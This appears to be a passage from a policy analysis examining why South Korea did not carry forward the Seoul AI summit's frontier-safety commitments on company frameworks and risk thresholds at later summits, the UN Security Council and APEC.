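One question was what problems companies face when they have not yet built a frontier system or produced a framework, and what help they would find useful. This was relevant to Samsung, which had not yet produced its framework. Whether Samsung or Naver attended is unknown. MSIT was not among the organisers.

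The Paris summit could have taken over the checking, as Dennis and colleagues had urged in January 2025. This would have suited the summit series' original aims. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security institute, lists among them a venue where companies could present and improve their frameworks.

At France's AI Action Summit, safety was part of one track out of five, under the heading of trust. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. Both were disappointed advocates of stronger safety rules, but the official record supports them. In the summit's statement, leaders praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings as essential to cooperation on AI safety but only "note[d] the voluntary commitments launched there".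 They also listed coming events where they would follow up on their own commitments, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but company frameworks were not among the subjects.

No official count of who had met the deadline seems to exist. The United Nations' International Telecommunication Union used the Midas Project's scorecard, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, when it covered the subject in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

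A year later, India collected the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments from AI companies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as two voluntary pledges. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), companies would improve understanding of how people use AI in practice, to inform policy on matters such as jobs, and would support evaluations across languages and contexts.

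The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists seven signatories of the Seoul Commitments among the participants: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. It also lists four Indian developers but no Korean ones. The companies had gathered at a summit, in front of ministers, to make promises about frontier AI, so it would have been reasonable to ask the signatories about the promises they made in Seoul. No session or report on the Seoul frameworks has been found.

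The New Delhi pledges continued one smaller item from Seoul, the call for tests that suit different languages and cultures. It has lasted better than thresholds, perhaps because every host wants AI to work in its own languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that 89 countries and the EU endorsed the main declaration. One of the declaration's seven pillars covers trustworthiness together with energy efficiency, and most of the others concern skills, access, science and growth. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.), which introduces a collection of essays on the summit, traces the summit series' shift from the existential risks of frontier AI to its practical effects.

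### Where South Korea set the agenda

South Korea could not decide what France or India put on their programmes. It had much more say at three other meetings.

On 9 and 10 September 2024, South Korea hosted the second summit on responsible AI in the military domain, together with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. About 60 countries endorsed its Blueprint for Action, though China did not. Part of the Blueprint covers risks similar to the severe ones that ministers had described in May. The endorsing states stressed that AI must not help to spread weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorist groups, and that humans must keep control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. But the Blueprint is about the conduct of states and their armed forces. It does not cover what a commercial developer should do when its model becomes able to help spread weapons of mass destruction,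 which thresholds and frameworks would address.

The United Nations Security Council was a better place to raise the question. South Korea held the council's presidency in September 2025, and on 24 September President Lee Jae Myung chaired an open debate on AI and international peace and security. Yoshua Bengio was an invited speaker. Lee repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to be dangerous. The debate therefore touched on frontier risk, but no agreed text from it has turned up, and neither has a Korean proposal on thresholds or company frameworks. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the council that Washington rejected centralised international control of AI. That ruled out a binding text, but Lee could still have reminded companies of the promise they had made in Seoul.

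South Korea had the most time to pursue the Seoul agenda at APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, which it chaired throughout 2025. It hosted a ministers' meeting on digital policy and AI in Incheon in August and the leaders' meeting in Gyeongju at the end of October. The leaders adopted an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which aims to promote growth through AI innovation, spread skills and access, and encourage investment in infrastructure. Agreeing on an AI text was a diplomatic achievement because APEC includes both the United States and China, and China had joined neither of the government texts in Seoul.

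The APEC Initiative's aims include two of the three goals in the Seoul Declaration, innovation and inclusivity. The third, safety, appears mostly as a general wish for trustworthy AI, without the specific work on severe risks. Leaving that work out may have been necessary for consensus, because APEC works by unanimous agreement. APEC also deals mainly with trade and growth, so a text on biological weapons and rogue models would have been unusual for it.

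### Why South Korea did not carry these items forward

A partial explanation is that the summit series has no permanent secretariat of the kind Velasco and colleagues suggested. On this view, South Korea's responsibility ended when France took over as host. The handling of the company deadline is consistent with this, since France was responsible for the Paris programme.

Britain does not fit this explanation well. After May 2024 it had no more formal authority over the Seoul texts than South Korea did, yet it organised a conference, co-hosted the session in Paris and updated the list of signatories. Velasco and colleagues cite Seoul as an example of joint hosting, which they think can help continuity, but in practice Britain alone provided it. The structure explains why South Korea was free to stop. It would explain more if Korean officials had asked France for time on the programme and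 been refused, but no document showing this has come to light. The next two hosts, Switzerland in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, both signed the Ministerial Statement, so South Korea could still ask them for time on their programmes.

A change in Korean priorities is another possible explanation, and the APEC Initiative seems to support it, but the timing fits poorly. South Korea had adopted its goal of joining the top three AI powers before the summit, and Lee Jong-ho had left thresholds off his list on the day it closed. The change of government in June 2025 came too late to affect proposals that were due by February. Evidence of a shift would include signs that MSIT had begun work on thresholds in 2024 and then dropped it, such as a task force, a budget line or a draft. None has been found, which suggests that thresholds were never a high priority for South Korea.

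The remaining explanation, that Britain had the lead on frontier safety, has the best support for the months before Paris. Donelan claimed the role in public, Lee did not contest it, and British officials were involved in both events where companies and experts discussed thresholds face to face. An exchange of letters dividing the work between the two ministries would confirm this explanation, but a tacit understanding would have had much the same effect. The British lead explains the outcome less well, because Britain did not put forward a government proposal either. It also cannot explain the Security Council debate, where South Korea held the chair alone and had no senior partner to defer to. For that meeting and for APEC, South Korea's own preference for growth and wider access is the likelier reason.
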